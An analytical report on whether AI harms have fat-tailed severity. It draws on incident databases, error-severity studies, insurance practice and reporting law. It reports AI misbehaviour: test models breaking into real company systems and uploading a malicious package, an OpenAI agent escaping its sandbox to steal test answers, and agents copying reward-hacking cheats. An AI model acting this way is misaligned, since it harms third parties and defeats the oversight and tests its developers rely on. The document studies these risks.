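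Press coverage also distorts the record, because a large event is more likely to make the news than a small one. Suppose the true alpha is 1.2, and an event ten times as large is twice as likely to reach the database. The recorded events will then have an alpha of about 0.9, which implies an infinite mean even though the true mean is finite. But Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that news coverage favours sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow and widespread harms. If the slow harms include some of the largest, the record will make the tail look too thin.

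Self-driving cars are a rare case where press records of AI incidents can be checked against official ones. Companies that test the cars in California must report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared those reports with the press-based AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had at most four incidents in a month, while companies reported as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.12, and it rose only to 0.20 when one series was shifted by up to six months to allow for late news coverage. Some of the database's incidents happened outside California, which would lower the correlation, but someone using only the database would have missed most of the changes in the official count.

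It is also unclear what counts as one event. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged an American user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two incidents for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025, which they estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Of the 12, six concerned individuals, three were safety tests, and three were composite accounts, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Nearly all the conversations came from the composite accounts. The severity of this harm therefore has an enormous range if each database entry counts as an event, but if each conversation does, no event can harm many people beyond the user.

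A tail index doesn't depend directly on exposure, but the missing exposure data still matter because the AI Incident Database mixes systems whose use is growing at very different rates. If chatbots with mostly mild failures spread faster than self-driving cars, the combined tail will look thinner even if neither technology becomes safer. Analysts also need exposure data to estimate yearly risk, and California has such data for self-driving cars, while other fields lack them. Companies reported 23.4 million autonomous miles there between December 2020 and November 2024, and the AI Incident Database has 39 self-driving incidents from the same period, or about 1.7 per million miles. The rate appeared to fall over time, though the decline was small enough to be due to chance.

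### Two airliners and the meaning of AI

Incident 3 in the AI Incident Database covers the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, which killed 346 people in all. The Seattle Times' *Pilots struggled against Boeing's 737 MAX control system* (2018), one of the 20 reports filed under the incident, describes the Lion Air flight that crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. The other plane, an Ethiopian Airlines flight, crashed on 10 March 2019 (Belfer Center, *Boeing 737 Max Crashes*). The tracker rates the direct physical harm from the two crashes as 4.

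Both aircraft had a control system called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched up too steeply. On both flights the sensor was wrong. MCAS followed fixed rules and didn't learn from data, so many people wouldn't call it AI. The OECD's *Boeing 737 Max AI System Malfunction Leads to Fatal Crashes* (2020) counts it as AI because it "makes automated decisions based on sensor data", but most autopilots and much factory software also do this.

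One such decision can change the tail. Suppose a record contains 50 fatal incidents that each killed one person, so it shows no sign of a fat tail. If the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, are added as a single incident, the average rises from 1 death to 7.8, and one entry accounts for 87% of all deaths. If they are added as separate incidents, the worst accounts for 48%. Duplicate entries can also distort the total. The OECD's *Boeing 737 Max MCAS AI System Linked to Fatal Crashes* (2020) covers the investigations into Boeing and is a second entry for the same crashes. Adding up the deaths in both entries would give 692.

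The better definition depends on what someone wants to predict. The 737 MAX is good evidence about what can happen when a company lets software control a machine automatically and tells its operators too little, but it is poor evidence about whether a language model might help someone make a pathogen. The number of seats limits the deaths in one crash, but a flaw shared by every aircraft of the type can cause more crashes. Regulators stopped that harm by grounding the fleet after the second crash.

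Anyone who quotes a tail index for "AI incidents" should give it with and without the 737 MAX crashes. If the two figures differ a lot, the index mainly reflects a choice about what counts as AI.

### Equally accurate models with different errors

Tests of AI models can avoid some of these problems, because researchers choose the questions and see every answer. *ERRORQUAKE* put 10,000 factual questions to each of 21 models and graded each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (a confident fabrication) in half-point steps. Language models graded the answers first, and three human experts checked a sample of 519.

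The study describes each model's severity distribution with a slope, $b$, borrowed from earthquake research. When $b$ is 1, errors become ten times rarer with each additional point of severity. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both answered 58.6% of questions wrongly, but their slopes were 0.655 and 1.122, so each additional point made DeepSeek's errors about 4.5 times rarer and Ministral's about 13 times rarer. Of the 210 pairs of models, 85 had error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different slopes. With language models as the only graders, 31 pairs did.

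The slope is a fragile measure, though, because it depends on the severity at which the fit starts, and that differed between models. In the language models' grades, the fit started at 0.5 for DeepSeek and at 2.5 for Ministral, so it covered nearly all of DeepSeek's errors but only the worst of Ministral's. When every model had the same starting point, the number of pairs with distinct slopes ranged from 2 to 38, depending on the point used. The slope also had almost no correlation with the share of errors that were severe. A simpler test, which compared the number of errors graded 3 or higher, is more convincing. It found significant differences in 58 pairs of similarly accurate models. So accuracy alone can hide a difference in how often models make serious mistakes, even if $b$ is a doubtful way to measure it.

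*ERRORQUAKE* also tested whether small errors predict large ones. It fitted a slope to each model's errors on easy questions and used it to forecast the number of severe errors on hard questions. The forecasts put the models in roughly the right order, but the rank correlation was 0.44, below the target of 0.75 set in advance. The forecasts were far too low for 17 of the 21 models and within a factor of 1.5 for the other four. The slopes for easy and hard questions were nearly the same on average, but errors of every severity were more common on hard questions. A forecaster can therefore get the shape of the tail right and still underestimate the danger if people start using a system for harder tasks than those in its record.

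Mild and severe errors also tended to differ in kind. In the sample that humans checked, 71% of the mildest errors were failures to retrieve a fact, and none were fabrications. Among the most severe errors, 14% were retrieval failures and 39% were fabrications. The grading scale reserves its highest scores for fabrication, so this difference is partly true by definition and is only limited evidence that small and large errors have separate causes.

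In another check, *ERRORQUAKE* merged its nine grades into five levels, and the resulting ranking of models by slope had a correlation of only 0.16 with the original ranking. This is a problem for the incident tracker, which also uses five levels and applies them to a far wider range of outcomes.

These results measure the severity of errors, not the harm they cause. An invented court ruling scores 4 in a test, where it harms nobody, but in a real case it might mislead a judge, or a clerk might catch it within minutes. The harm depends on who relies on the answer and how many people do. The study also covers only models with public weights and at most about 37 billion parameters in use at a time, so the results may not apply to the most capable models.

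### When security tests reached real systems

In 2026, AI models from several companies broke into real computer systems during tests that were meant to involve only simulated ones. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four cases that Anthropic disclosed between 30 July and 9 September, all involving its Claude models. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

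Anthropic blamed the models' behavior as well as the configuration. It judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, which don't include a separate one reported by British government testers. Meta confirmed a similar break-in, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed one too, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

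These were incidents, since breaking into somebody's computer system is a harm even if the intruder damages nothing. They were also near misses of a damaging cyberattack. Once the models had got in, the harm they did depended largely on what the test had asked them to do. If an exercise had called for deleting files, the same mistake could have destroyed a real company's data. The malicious package is the most worrying case because other people's software can download it automatically from a public repository, so one upload can reach many victims, and the harm depends on how quickly somebody removes it.

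It is less clear that the cases were near misses of a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Most accounts of how that might happen involve a model that hides what it is doing or resists being shut down. Anthropic found no concealment, and the models were pursuing tasks that people had given them. But one step towards a loss of control did occur, because a model carried on despite signs that its actions were affecting the real world. The cases should therefore mildly reassure people who worry mainly about deceptive models, but not those who worry about reckless ones.

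To treat the break-ins as precursors, an analyst would have to estimate how likely each was to end in serious harm. Nuclear analysts have failure rates for pumps and generators, but nobody has comparable figures for how often a model damages a system it has wrongly entered, or how often the victims notice in time. Even the rate of break-ins is uncertain without the number of tests, since four cases would be 2% of 200 tests but 0.002% of 200,000.

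The cases from different companies may not be independent either. Developers build similar tests and train models in similar ways, so one weakness could have affected several companies. The first disclosure may also have prompted other companies to search their logs. A cluster of reports within a few weeks is therefore weak evidence that the problem became more common.

Events like these barely appear in the severity data. The MIT AI Risk Initiative classifies only 2% of the tracker's incidents as occurring before a system's release. A break-in that did little damage would also get low ratings for physical and financial harm, even if it showed that two safeguards, the test's isolation and the model's own judgment, had failed together.

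### What companies must report

The European Union's AI Act requires providers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act says pose "systemic risk", must report them to the EU's AI Office. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) quotes the Act's definition. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

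- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

California's SB 53 is narrower. Mengesha and colleagues describe it as applying to only a handful of developers of the most advanced models. It sets the threshold for catastrophic harm at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It also covers some security breaches and losses of control. A similar law in New York takes effect in 2027. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required reports of incidents specifically involving AI.

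Both laws leave out most near misses. Gomez and colleagues point out that even the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, counts under SB 53 only if it leads to actual harm. They identify one trigger in SB 53 that doesn't require confirmed harm, which is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. In the EU, a breach of fundamental rights is a partial exception, because it need not involve injury or financial loss.

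On this reading, companies probably had no duty to report most of the 2026 break-ins under either law. Anthropic found no concealment, and no one reported any deaths, or damage large enough to meet the laws' thresholds. In the EU, a break-in that exposed personal data might count as a breach of fundamental rights, but a company would first have to work out which laws apply and what counts as breaking them. By contrast, American air traffic controllers must report some near misses.

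Reports that do reach the authorities may not help researchers much. The EU's national authorities and its AI Office have no mandate to combine or publish the reports, and California doesn't require public disclosure. SB 53's high reporting threshold is only a limited problem for estimating a tail, because analysts discard small events anyway. But a record limited to disasters at a handful of companies could stay empty for many years, leaving researchers with very little data.

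### Closing the gaps

Gomez and colleagues propose requiring reports of a few kinds of event even if no one has been harmed: a model giving help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over a model. They borrow the idea from the World Health Organization, which requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox. This approach makes sense for AI because the developer may see the dangerous event but not the harm, which happens elsewhere. The proposed rule would probably have covered the 2026 break-ins, if "loss of control" includes a model attacking the wrong target.

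They also want regulators to assess related incidents together. xAI's chatbot Grok was generating about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at its peak. Each image might rate a 2 or 3 for severity, but the whole set would rate a 4 or 5. EU rules already require banks to combine computer failures with the same root cause. For harms with no clear beginning or end, Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a normal range and requiring a report when the rate falls outside it. OpenAI has said that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. A rule that treated this rate as an emergency every week would soon become meaningless, but a jump to 0.14% would be worth investigating.

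Gomez and colleagues tried their own criteria on ten cases. Five qualified for international escalation and two for a lower-level alert. Although the criteria were designed with near misses in mind, they excluded the other three cases, including an alleged ricin plot that the researchers themselves describe as a near miss.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* proposes extending the EU's reporting duty to all types of incident, with deadlines from 24 hours for the worst to 15 days for the mildest. It also proposes protecting companies from some liability when they disclose near misses. Such protection has worked in aviation, and companies have good reason to want it, since reporting a break-in is also an admission to the victim. But regulators could end up shielding companies from the consequences of carelessness. A reasonable compromise would be to stop victims from using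 the report in court but let them sue using other evidence.

Mengesha and colleagues focus on how to analyse the reports. They recommend that analysts state exactly who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period, then estimate the harm and the exposure separately. If the plausible range for either spans more than a factor of 100, they recommend giving no estimate. That rule is sensible for trends in common harms, but for rare disasters it would nearly always rule out an estimate, and a very wide range can still help someone decide how much to spend on prevention.

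These proposals would produce a larger and better record, but most would still give severity only as a level on a scale. To estimate a tail, analysts need at least rough figures for deaths, injuries and money lost. For a near miss, they need to know which safeguards failed and which held. They also need the number of tests or uses in which the event could have happened. Otherwise, a company that searches its logs carefully and finds ten break-ins will look more dangerous than one that never checks.

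## What reasons are there to expect a fat or a thin tail for AI?

The incident record is too coarse to show how quickly AI harms become rarer as they get larger, so we have to look at how AI failures grow and what stops them. Some features of AI let one fault harm many people, while others keep most faults small. The tail may differ between financial losses and deaths, and the worst outcomes may follow a different distribution from the rest.

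### A thousand copies of one flaw

Suppose a thousand companies each run an AI system with a 1% chance per year of a failure costing $1 million. If they built their systems separately, the failures are independent. Now suppose they all run copies of one model instead. Each year there is a 0.5% chance that a hidden flaw makes every copy fail, and otherwise each copy has about a 0.5% chance of failing on its own.

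| | Separate systems | Copies with a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly loss | $10 million | $10 million |
| Loss in a typical year | about $10 million | about $5 million |
| Chance of losing at least $30 million | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 200 |
| Chance of losing at least $100 million | 1 in 10⁶⁴ | 1 in 200 |

In 199 years out of 200, the copies look about twice as safe as the separate systems. A ten-year record has a 95% chance of containing no shared failure, so an analyst who relied on it would probably recommend the copies.

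A single shared flaw produces a spike at $1 billion, which looks more like a dragon king than a Pareto tail. A Pareto tail needs flaws that reach different numbers of systems. AI has these too. A bad setting may affect one company, a bug in a popular application affects all its customers, and a fault in the underlying model can affect every application built on it. Alpha is 1 if flaws that reach ten times as many systems are ten times rarer, and about 0.5 if they are only three times rarer.

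Trout and colleagues give examples of the larger kinds. Researchers found that every agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision) built with Salesforce's Agentforce had a vulnerability that could have leaked customer data. In 2025, OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because the model was flattering users and reinforcing some people's delusions. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so one update could introduce the same weakness at many businesses on the same day, which doesn't happen with human employees.

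Using several providers helps less than one might hope. *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a warning from researchers at the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen that losses can spread even where providers differ. One possible reason is that some *jailbreaks*, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, work on many companies' models. Developers may also make their models more alike by trying to raise their scores on the same benchmarks, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*.

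### Outages and silent errors

Many services also depend on the same few suppliers to keep running. Three cloud companies provide roughly 60% of the computing that AI agents use. Insurance Business reports industry estimates that a November 2025 outage at one major technology provider caused $5 billion to $15 billion in losses. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024 cost the United States tens of billions of dollars.

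Both events happened without AI. Analysts at Guy Carpenter, a reinsurance broker, argue that AI alone doesn't create the single points of failure that usually concern catastrophe modellers, though they expect it to make cyber events more frequent and more severe (Casualty Actuarial Society's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*). This seems right for outages, because an AI company going offline is much like a cloud company going offline, and Trout and colleagues report that most application developers keep a backup with another provider.

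A model that keeps running but gives bad answers is a newer problem. Customers notice an outage within minutes, but a model that misreads one invoice in fifty could do so for months without anyone noticing, and a backup is useless until someone does. Trout and colleagues warn that agents often fail this way, producing plausible but wrong results while appearing to work normally.

### Failures that spread

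A failure doesn't have to start everywhere at once if it can spread. Suppose one grows by a steady percentage each hour, as a computer worm does while it still has machines to infect, and that there is always the same chance per hour of somebody stopping it. Let $g$ be the growth rate and $s$ the rate at which people stop such failures. A failure that starts at size 1 needs $\ln(x)/g$ hours to reach size $x$, so the chance that it gets that far is

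$$P(X > x) = e^{-s \ln(x)/g} = x^{-s/g}$$

If failures grow exponentially at rate $g$ and people stop them at a constant rate $s$, their sizes have a Pareto tail with alpha equal to $s/g$. If both rates are 10% an hour, alpha is 1, and one failure in a million grows at least a millionfold, a size it takes about six days to reach. If people respond twice as fast, only one in a trillion grows that much. If failures instead grow twice as fast, one in a thousand does. Modest changes in either rate therefore have a very large effect on the chance of extreme failures.

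Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether *reward hacking*, which means getting a passing grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading, spreads between agents. In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, Vaid set programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed or report the problem, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

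When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. Among agents who saw a record in which the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of the 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see six neighbours' previous work. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Of the other agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, or by about 40% a round. If cheating kept growing that fast, people would need at least a 29% chance of stopping it in each round to keep alpha above 1.

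Some of that cheating was not copied, however. About 21 agents in each network (11%) cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of those who saw an empty record. Two neighbours might therefore both cheat because they had seen honest work fail, without either copying the other. The experiments with a shared record are better evidence of copying, because Vaid controlled what each agent saw.

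The spread also depended heavily on the circumstances. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. In one experiment, a warning from an honest agent cut the number of cheaters from 61 out of 80 to 12, and a second warning cut it to 2. But warnings worked far less well once the system had accepted the cheat, and 82% of agents then cheated despite them.

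Vaid's results are good evidence that misbehaviour can spread quickly among agents that share their work, but they don't show how much harm it would do. Each cheat was a wrong answer to an exercise, and 200 such answers are still 200 trivial failures. They would amount to one large failure if all the code went into the same system, or if the behaviour that spread were dangerous in itself, such as attacking other computers.

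A few feedback loops have occurred outside the laboratory. In early 2023, people persuaded Microsoft's Bing Chat to act out an "evil" persona and posted the results online. The chatbot then found those posts when it searched the web, which made the persona easier to bring out. Trout and colleagues report that no such loop between AI systems has yet lasted long or caused catastrophic losses.

### People who want to do harm

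Attackers can cause more harm than accidents because they can look for the failure that would do the most damage. Suppose a system can fail in 100 ways, and the severities follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and an alpha of 1. If an accident triggers one of these failures at random, the median harm is 2. If an attacker finds the worst of the 100, the median harm is about 145, and the chance of harm above a million rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. If the severities were instead exponential with a mean of 1, the attacker would raise the median only from 0.7 to 5. Malice therefore matters most when the tail is already fat. It makes extreme events of every size more common, but it doesn't by itself change alpha.

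Attackers can also defeat safeguards that work well against accidents. Independent safeguards will rarely all fail in the same accident, but an attacker who can keep trying will look for a case where they do.

AI could also give more people the means to cause extreme harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that one motivated person with AI might accomplish what once took teams of experts and a lot of money. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

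Still, few people want to cause as much harm as possible. Fraudsters want money, and harm on a scale that draws police attention worldwide would make it harder to get. Even terrorism, in which people do intend to kill, has a thinner tail than war. But even a very small number of people who want to cause mass harm could do so if AI removes the practical obstacles that have stopped them until now.

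### What could keep the tail thin

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for a less alarming view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI, like electricity, to transform society over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new methods, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect people to keep control of AI by fairly ordinary means, such as audits, monitoring and fail-safes.

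Most AI failures may have to pass through a slow step before they can do great harm. For example, a laboratory would have to grow the pathogen, a factory would have to build the faulty part, or a bank would have to make the payment. Each delay gives somebody a chance to notice the failure.

A reliable deadline for stopping a failure would help even more, because it would cap the tail. If a failure doubles every hour and an automatic cut-off always stops it after ten hours, it can grow to only about a thousand times its original size. Stock exchanges have similar rules that halt trading when prices fall too fast. Trout and colleagues want "circuit breakers" for networks of AI agents, but these still need developing.

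Some evidence suggests that institutions do slow the use and release of AI. In one survey that Trout and colleagues cite, about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI for fear of errors. Anthropic at first restricted access to Mythos so that defenders could fix their systems, and wider releases of such models have since been delayed, partly over national security. Developers also rebuild much of the software around AI every few months, so many flaws disappear before anybody exploits them.

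Anaesthesia is an encouraging precedent. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, American anaesthetists and their insurers pooled data on claims to find out what was going wrong. By the 1990s, deaths had fallen from one in 10,000 patients to one in 100,000. The share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage also fell, from 56% to 32%, so the remaining accidents were less severe as well as rarer. This is the opposite of what happened with reactors after Three Mile Island. However, an anaesthetist normally has one patient at a time, so the profession never had to deal with one mistake harming thousands.

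The obstacles are also weaker than they look. In another survey, only one in five businesses had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a report by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum from the risk modelling firm CyberCube, warns that the time between discovering a software flaw and exploiting it is shrinking from months to hours. The report also describes a failure of isolation from the internet, which was supposed to be one of the obstacles. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from an offline test environment by finding unknown bugs. It reached the internet through another of OpenAI's computers and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal information that would help it cheat on the test.

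The case for a thin or capped tail is strongest for deaths, because software usually can't kill without machinery, materials or people. It is much weaker for money and data, which an AI system can reach directly and at the speed of software. For both kinds of harm, the case depends on people still being able to stop a system once they notice the problem.

### Catastrophe as a separate process

The risk of human extinction might be unrelated to the tail of the present distribution. In the incidents on record, people could switch the system off, reverse the update or ground the fleet. In many extinction scenarios, an AI system prevents them from doing so. The stopping rate $s$ then drops to zero, and the harm grows until everyone is dead. We can't estimate how likely this is from a tail fitted to failures that people were able to stop.

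The data would not reveal the omission either. Suppose that deaths from AI follow a Pareto tail with an alpha of 1, so that one fatal event in a million kills more than a million people. Suppose also that one fatal event in 100,000 sets off a separate process that always kills more than a million. The true risk of an event that deadly is then 11 times what the Pareto tail implies, but a record of 2,000 fatal events would have a 98% chance of containing none.

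The two risks may not have the same exposure. Ordinary incidents increase as people use AI more, but the chance of losing control might depend instead on how many new and more capable systems developers build. In that case, a billion extra conversations with an old chatbot would add almost nothing to the chance of losing control.

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, offers a mathematical version of this idea. Let $c$ be some property of an AI system, such as its computing power or how independently it acts, and let $c^*$ be a critical value. In simplified form, the loss is

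$$Y = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } c < c^* \\ k\,(c - c^*)^b & \text{if } c \ge c^* \end{cases}$$

where $k$ and $b$ are positive constants. Below the threshold there is no loss at all, so no number of safe years would reveal what lies above it.

The model doesn't show that losses above the threshold have a fat tail, though, because that depends on how far $c$ is likely to overshoot. If $b$ is 1 and the overshoots follow an exponential distribution, so do the losses. Perrier gets a Pareto-like tail by assuming that the overshoots have one. In this form of the model, a system just past the threshold also does hardly any harm, so crossing the threshold isn't in itself catastrophic. The model is useful as a statement of the hypothesis, but nobody has identified $c$ or measured $c^*$.

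If such a process could cause extinction, society would also lose its usual way of making tails thinner, which is learning from past harm. The anaesthetists improved by studying patients who had died, but as *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out, nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe afterwards.

### How insurers treat correlated losses

Insurers already have to make decisions about the tail, and they mostly try to avoid covering it. To cover losses in all but the worst year in a thousand, an insurer would need about $21 million for the thousand separate systems and $1 billion for the copies. The average loss is the same in both cases, so a premium based on it would be far too low for the copies.

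*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using insurers' public statements. Several insurers cover a model's false statements, which tend to harm one client at a time. One exclusion, from the insurer W. R. Berkley, removes cover for 39 of the 55 threats. No publicly described product covers the combined losses if a major model fails and many policyholders claim at once.

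Insurers do cover hurricanes, which also produce many claims at once. But a hurricane comes from outside the insured businesses, and its wind speed roughly indicates how large the losses will be. Leung and colleagues point out that neither is true of a model failure. A catastrophe bond passes extreme losses to investors when an agreed measurement crosses a threshold, so it is hard to create one for model failures, where nobody has agreed on what to measure.

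Much of insurers' exposure to AI is still accidental. As of March 2026, more than 90% of their exposure to AI agents came from older policies that neither mentioned nor excluded AI, according to Trout and colleagues. Insurers usually limit explicit AI cover to tens of millions of dollars and exclude large failures at model providers. In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that insurers seemed to be preparing more exclusions. In October, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

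These exclusions show that people with money at stake don't trust the available estimates, but they don't prove that the tail is fat. An insurer will avoid a risk it can't price, even if the risk turns out to be modest. Some of the warnings also come from companies that sell AI insurance or risk models, including the one that led Trout and colleagues' report.

Exclusions limit what insurers pay, but someone else still bears the harm, and suddenly withdrawing cover could make it worse. After the attacks of September 2001, the market for terrorism insurance collapsed, which delayed large construction projects and grounded airlines until governments stepped in. Trout and colleagues suggest that an AI disaster with $100 billion in direct damage could cost the American economy several trillion dollars if insurers, businesses and investors all pulled back.

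### Borrowing a tail from another field

Modellers don't have the data on extreme AI losses needed to fit a tail, so they use data from comparable events. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) calls this the only way to estimate how likely extreme AI losses are to occur together, and suggests using cloud outages, software supply chain failures and faulty model updates.

An earlier paper, *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025), uses the example of an imaginary delivery business with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse, and delivering them. For each stage, Perrier borrows a curve that researchers already use for similar work, which he calls a *lookalike distribution*. To represent AI, he improves the usual result but adds a 2% chance of drawing from a different curve, meant to represent extreme failures.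 For warehouse robots, the average picking time falls from 10 units to 8, with a 2% chance of a delay drawn from a Pareto distribution.

In one simulation, using AI at all three stages reduced the average total from 13.0 to 11.8 but raised the average of the worst 5% of results from 50 to 63. Perrier chose inputs in which AI makes ordinary days better and bad days worse, so this result is not evidence that AI has that effect. A second method, which moved the business between working and failed states, gave a higher average with AI than without it.

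The forecasting errors meant to be extreme average 3.74, while the ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 10, so the "extreme" errors are usually smaller than the ordinary ones. The first simulation also links the three stages with a *Gaussian copula*, a formula for correlated quantities under which the most extreme values still occur almost independently, so it poorly represents a flaw shared by all three stages.

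Commercial modellers borrow their tail for AI mainly from cyber insurance. According to CyberCube, insurers treat AI as a multiplier of existing cyber risks, not as a separate class (Insurance Times (2026)). A multiplier makes attacks more frequent without changing alpha. But if AI also makes attacks spread faster than defenders can respond, alpha should fall, and the borrowed tail will be too thin. CyberCube's report on AI catastrophes also notes that an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude, but can't easily show whether Claude is drafting emails or approving payments, and the possible loss depends on which.

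Borrowing a tail estimate from another technology is reasonable when the harm grows in the same way, people can stop it about as quickly, and the upper limit is similar. Cloud outages meet these conditions well as a model for outages at AI companies. For a hidden fault in a widely used model, Leung and colleagues suggest the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which hackers compromised software that many organisations relied on. The comparison is fair for how many customers one fault can reach, but less so for how long a model's subtle errors might go unnoticed. Nothing in the cyber record is close to an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI. The tail index for data breaches, for example, describes the number of people whose records were exposed, almost none of whom died.

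The estimated tail for AI depends largely on which field supplies the data. With the tail index from data breaches, an event a thousand times larger than the threshold is over a hundred times as likely as with the index from terrorist attacks. An analyst could defend either field as a comparison for AI-assisted attacks, so an honest analyst would have to report both results.

Perrier recommends updating the borrowed curves as data on AI come in. That should work well for ordinary failures, which will soon supply plenty of data. The tail will stay borrowed for much longer, because only very large failures would supply the data needed to replace it.

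## Would smaller AI incidents precede a catastrophe?

If an AI catastrophe would start the way ordinary incidents do, people should see many harmless versions of it first. If it would come from something that produces no smaller failures, the incident record is no guide to it. Both kinds may be possible, so it helps to give each its own term:

$$\text{catastrophes per year} = \sum_k \lambda_k\, p_k + \mu$$

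Here $\lambda_k$ is the number of incidents of kind $k$ per year, $p_k$ is the probability of catastrophe given such an incident, and $\mu$ is the yearly rate of catastrophes that no smaller incident precedes. Nuclear analysts calculate a similar sum from precursor events at reactors. People who disagree about whether smaller incidents would precede an AI catastrophe mostly disagree about the size of $\mu$.

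Suppose ordinary incidents lead to 0.001 catastrophes a year and other causes lead to $\mu$ a year. If $\mu$ is 0.0001, halving every kind of incident cuts the total risk by 45%. If $\mu$ is 0.01, it cuts the total risk by less than 5%, even though the number of incidents falls just as much.

A short record without catastrophes puts only a weak upper limit on their rate, $\mu$. By the 3/n rule, the four years without one since the release of ChatGPT rule out only rates above about 0.75 catastrophes a year.

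If each incident of a certain kind has a 1% chance of becoming a catastrophe, there is a 90% chance that at least ten will occur before the first catastrophe. If each has a 30% chance, the probability of at least ten earlier incidents is 3%. As the chance per incident approaches 100%, the first incident will probably be the catastrophe.

### Why there might be warnings

The main argument for a small $\mu$ is that AI improves gradually, so weaker systems will try dangerous things and fail before stronger ones succeed. Researchers often call such failures *warning shots*. Suppose each generation of models makes ten attempts at something catastrophic, either for a malicious user or on their own. Each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success in the first generation, 1% in the second and 10% in the third. There is about a 90% chance that every attempt in the first two generations fails, which would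 give people twenty failures to study before the danger became acute. If capabilities jumped from the first level to the third, people would have only ten to study.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people must get the first dangerously capable system right, because a failure would kill everyone. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that there may be no second chance with such a system, but he thinks people can learn something from the failures of weaker ones.

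There may be less time to learn from smaller incidents than there used to be. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, studied how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its main finding: capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. If models would once have taken two years to go from failing at something dangerous to succeeding, they would now take one, which halves the time for warnings to appear and people to respond. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

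Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to interpret that evidence.

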